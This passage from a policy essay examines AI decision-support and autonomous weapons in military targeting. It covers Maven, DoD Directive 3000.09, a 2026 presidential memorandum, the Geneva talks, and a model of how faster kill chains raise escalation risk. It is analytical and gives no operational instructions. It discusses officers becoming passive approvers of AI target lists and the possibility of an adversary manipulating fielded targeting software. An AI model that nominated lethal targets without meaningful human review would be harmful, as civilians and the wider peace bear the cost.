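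The US Army may be best placed to run this experiment. Using Maven, about 20 people in its 18th Airborne Corps have matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff, according to Kahn and colleagues. An exercise that already measures how fast a staff finds targets could also record which targets it refuses. Officers may be bolder or more careless in an exercise because they know nobody will die, but this would affect all four groups, so the differences between them could still be informative.

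A scripted enemy cannot become frightened, so this design would test only the attacker's decisions. A second experiment could put teams of people on the other side and show them 20 strikes on their territory, without telling them how the attacker chose the targets. Half the teams would see the strikes land within an hour and the other half over two days. If more of the first group moved their nuclear weapons out of storage, the faster pace would have raised the danger even though the attacker had made the same decisions.

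## Which steps the rules cover

Most government rules on automation in the kill chain apply to weapons, so they cover the engage step and any earlier step that the weapon carries out itself. They usually don't cover software that gives a person a list of targets.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version. Scharre, who also warns about flash wars, led the group that drafted the original (Scharre 2023). According to FAS, an American research group, the 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon much as Bode does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

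The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or define "appropriate" as a fixed number of seconds, so a captain who sets a ship's missile defences to automatic may well comply with it.

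These requirements are directly relevant to flash war, because the directive is meant to prevent failures such as a swarm firing at a glint of sunlight. But Altmann and Sauer doubted that testing would find such failures.

The directive does not cover target nomination by decision-support software, because it does not extend to such software at all, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because officials assume it preserves human judgment as long as a person gives the order.

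As a result, whether the directive covers a program can depend on where it runs. If engineers install an image-recognition model in a missile that searches for trucks and attacks them, the directive covers every step from find to engage. If they install the same model in an operations centre, where it marks trucks on an officer's map, the directive doesn't seem to cover it, even if the officer bombs every truck it marks.

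In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 comparison for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun explain why people treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software differently. They divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision support can work in several. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target may attack it at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it.

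That extra person is a safeguard when they have time to check. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the distinction can blur in practice, and that the person may become a passive approver. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was close to being one.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so this section assesses the 2023 text.

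The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster. It also requires that all AI used in national security, including software that nominates targets, be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. But an officer could meet that standard by watching a list of strikes and stopping the occasional bad one, without examining each target beforehand.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the update treat the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The requirement to perform reliably under realistic conditions would then presumably apply to the whole chain, including its databases, and a realistic test might include an entry as old as the one for the school in Minab. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller change to the existing definitions.

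Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations. He also worried that if an accident could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to American forces, an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating software the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. This is close to Johnson's idea of catalytic war, except that the aim is to split allies.

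Of the American texts, a House draft of the annual defence bill covers the upstream steps most clearly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the draft would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. It would settle which software the rules cover but not how strict they are, since guidelines could require anything from a training course to a second reviewer for every target.

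The Pentagon's targeting doctrine already covers all six steps, and the latest version describes a future with more automation. The newest public edition of the Joint Chiefs' manual dates from 2018, but NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

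The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for what their forces attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is consistent with the doctrine, which describes the future, but does not specify how long humans will stay in the loop.

Private companies can also set limits. In its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The Pentagon had already adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*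 reports. Anthropic's weapons condition concerned the engage step, and neither condition would have stopped Maven's staff from using Claude to help prepare a target list that a person then approved.

The Pentagon is reorganizing to use more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robotic systems is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

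### Geneva and the declarations

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule. Their review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters.

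The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross saw it as a missed opportunity. The committee wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

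A ban on unpredictable weapons could make a flash war less likely, but only if its drafters considered how weapons interact. Two swarms that are each predictable on a test range might behave unpredictably when they meet. A ban on targeting people would do less, because drones that shoot only at other drones could still start a flash war.

Neither ban would cover Lavender or Maven, since in both cases people gave the order to strike. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways in which governments could deal with such systems: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or doing nothing specific. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. Adding decision support to the existing talks now looks difficult for at least two years,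 because the new mandate is about weapons and countries that already resist binding rules on those are unlikely to welcome a wider subject.

Governments have also issued texts on military AI in general, and their subject includes software for finding and nominating targets. The United States published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in November 2023, the REAIM series of international summits produced a "blueprint for action" in September 2024, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution that December. None of these texts is binding, so a government that found its targeting staff approving names in 20 seconds might be embarrassed by them but would not have broken a treaty.

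### Would the proposals slow anything down?

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also call for legal reviews of the software and for logs that let investigators reconstruct its output.

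Naming a person mostly helps after the strike. In the Minab case, investigators would know whom to ask about what was on the screen and how long the decision took. Being named might also make some officers more careful, though others might rely on the software's recommendation as their defence.

Reviewing each target would improve accuracy, but whether it slows strikes depends on the target. Suppose the American force in Iran had spent ten minutes reviewing each target at each of the four upstream steps. At 330 strikes a day, that review would take 13,200 minutes a day, or 22 people working ten hours each. A military that hired them could keep bombing buildings at the same rate. But the launcher in the opening example would escape, because 40 minutes of review is longer than the 18 minutes before it reached its tunnel.

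The rule would therefore slow the pursuit of mobile launchers, where a strike is most likely to look like an attack on nuclear forces, and have little effect on the rest of the campaign. That might reduce the risk of escalation, but commanders would also push hardest for an exemption for these strikes.

The essay in War on the Rocks proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgments must stay human, before they finish building AI into their targeting. These limits could change as the technology improves. For now, the essay would clearly have humans judge, among other things, whether a lawful strike is wise, given its effect on coalition partners, local people or peace talks. Such a rule could prevent an escalatory strike. For example, a policy adviser might object to striking an air base close to an enemy's nuclear headquarters.

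Such a rule has a gap, though, because an adviser judges one strike at a time while the enemy reacts to all of them. Each of 50 strikes on launchers could be sensible on its own, even though together they look like the start of a disarming attack. Somebody would have to be responsible for judging their combined effect.

Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents is the only one of the three that involves the adversary, and the only one aimed mainly at escalation. It would cover the engage step and attribution. After India's missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan waited two days for an explanation, and an agreed forum might have produced one sooner. The agreement would not cover target nomination, because no military is likely to tell a rival how it finds targets. The forum would also depend on honest reports, and the Trump administration at first blamed Iran for the Minab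 strike.

### The cost of slowing down alone

One objection is that a military that slows its kill chain while its enemy does not may lose the war. The Pentagon's new doctrine cites adversaries' progress in AI as one reason the United States may need complete autonomy. The essay in War on the Rocks accepts that a military must at least match its enemy's capabilities, but argues that restraint helps hold alliances together and that its proposed AI critic need not slow the kill chain.

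Using software to check targets works for accuracy but not for escalation, where the problem is the lost time. If software checks 1,000 targets as quickly as it finds them, fewer civilians may die, but the other government still has to respond to 1,000 strikes in a day, and diplomats gain no time to call.

The flash-war model can show what one side achieves by slowing down unilaterally. The earlier case has people authorizing every strike, *g* at 1.2, and four days for outsiders to intervene. An exchange takes as long as the two sides' replies combined.

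| One side replies after | The other replies after | Exchanges in four days | Size of attacks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 8 | 18.5 times the first |
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 5.3 | 7 times |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 4 | 4.3 times |

One side can achieve most of the slowdown without the other's consent. But in the model, each side waits for a reply before it attacks again. India and Pakistan roughly did this in May 2025, when each government wanted to answer the other without starting a full war. An enemy that is trying to win will not wait. If it attacks every six hours, it makes 16 attacks in four days while the slower side makes eight.

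The objection is therefore strongest in a war for survival and against moving targets. A ship's crew doesn't have an hour to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. The objection is much weaker for fixed sites once the war has started and surprise no longer matters. The school in Minab had been in the same place for years, and spending a day checking it would have made almost no difference to the campaign. A rule could require a day of checking for buildings and exempt missile defence, but the review that Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose would apply equally to every AI-generated target.
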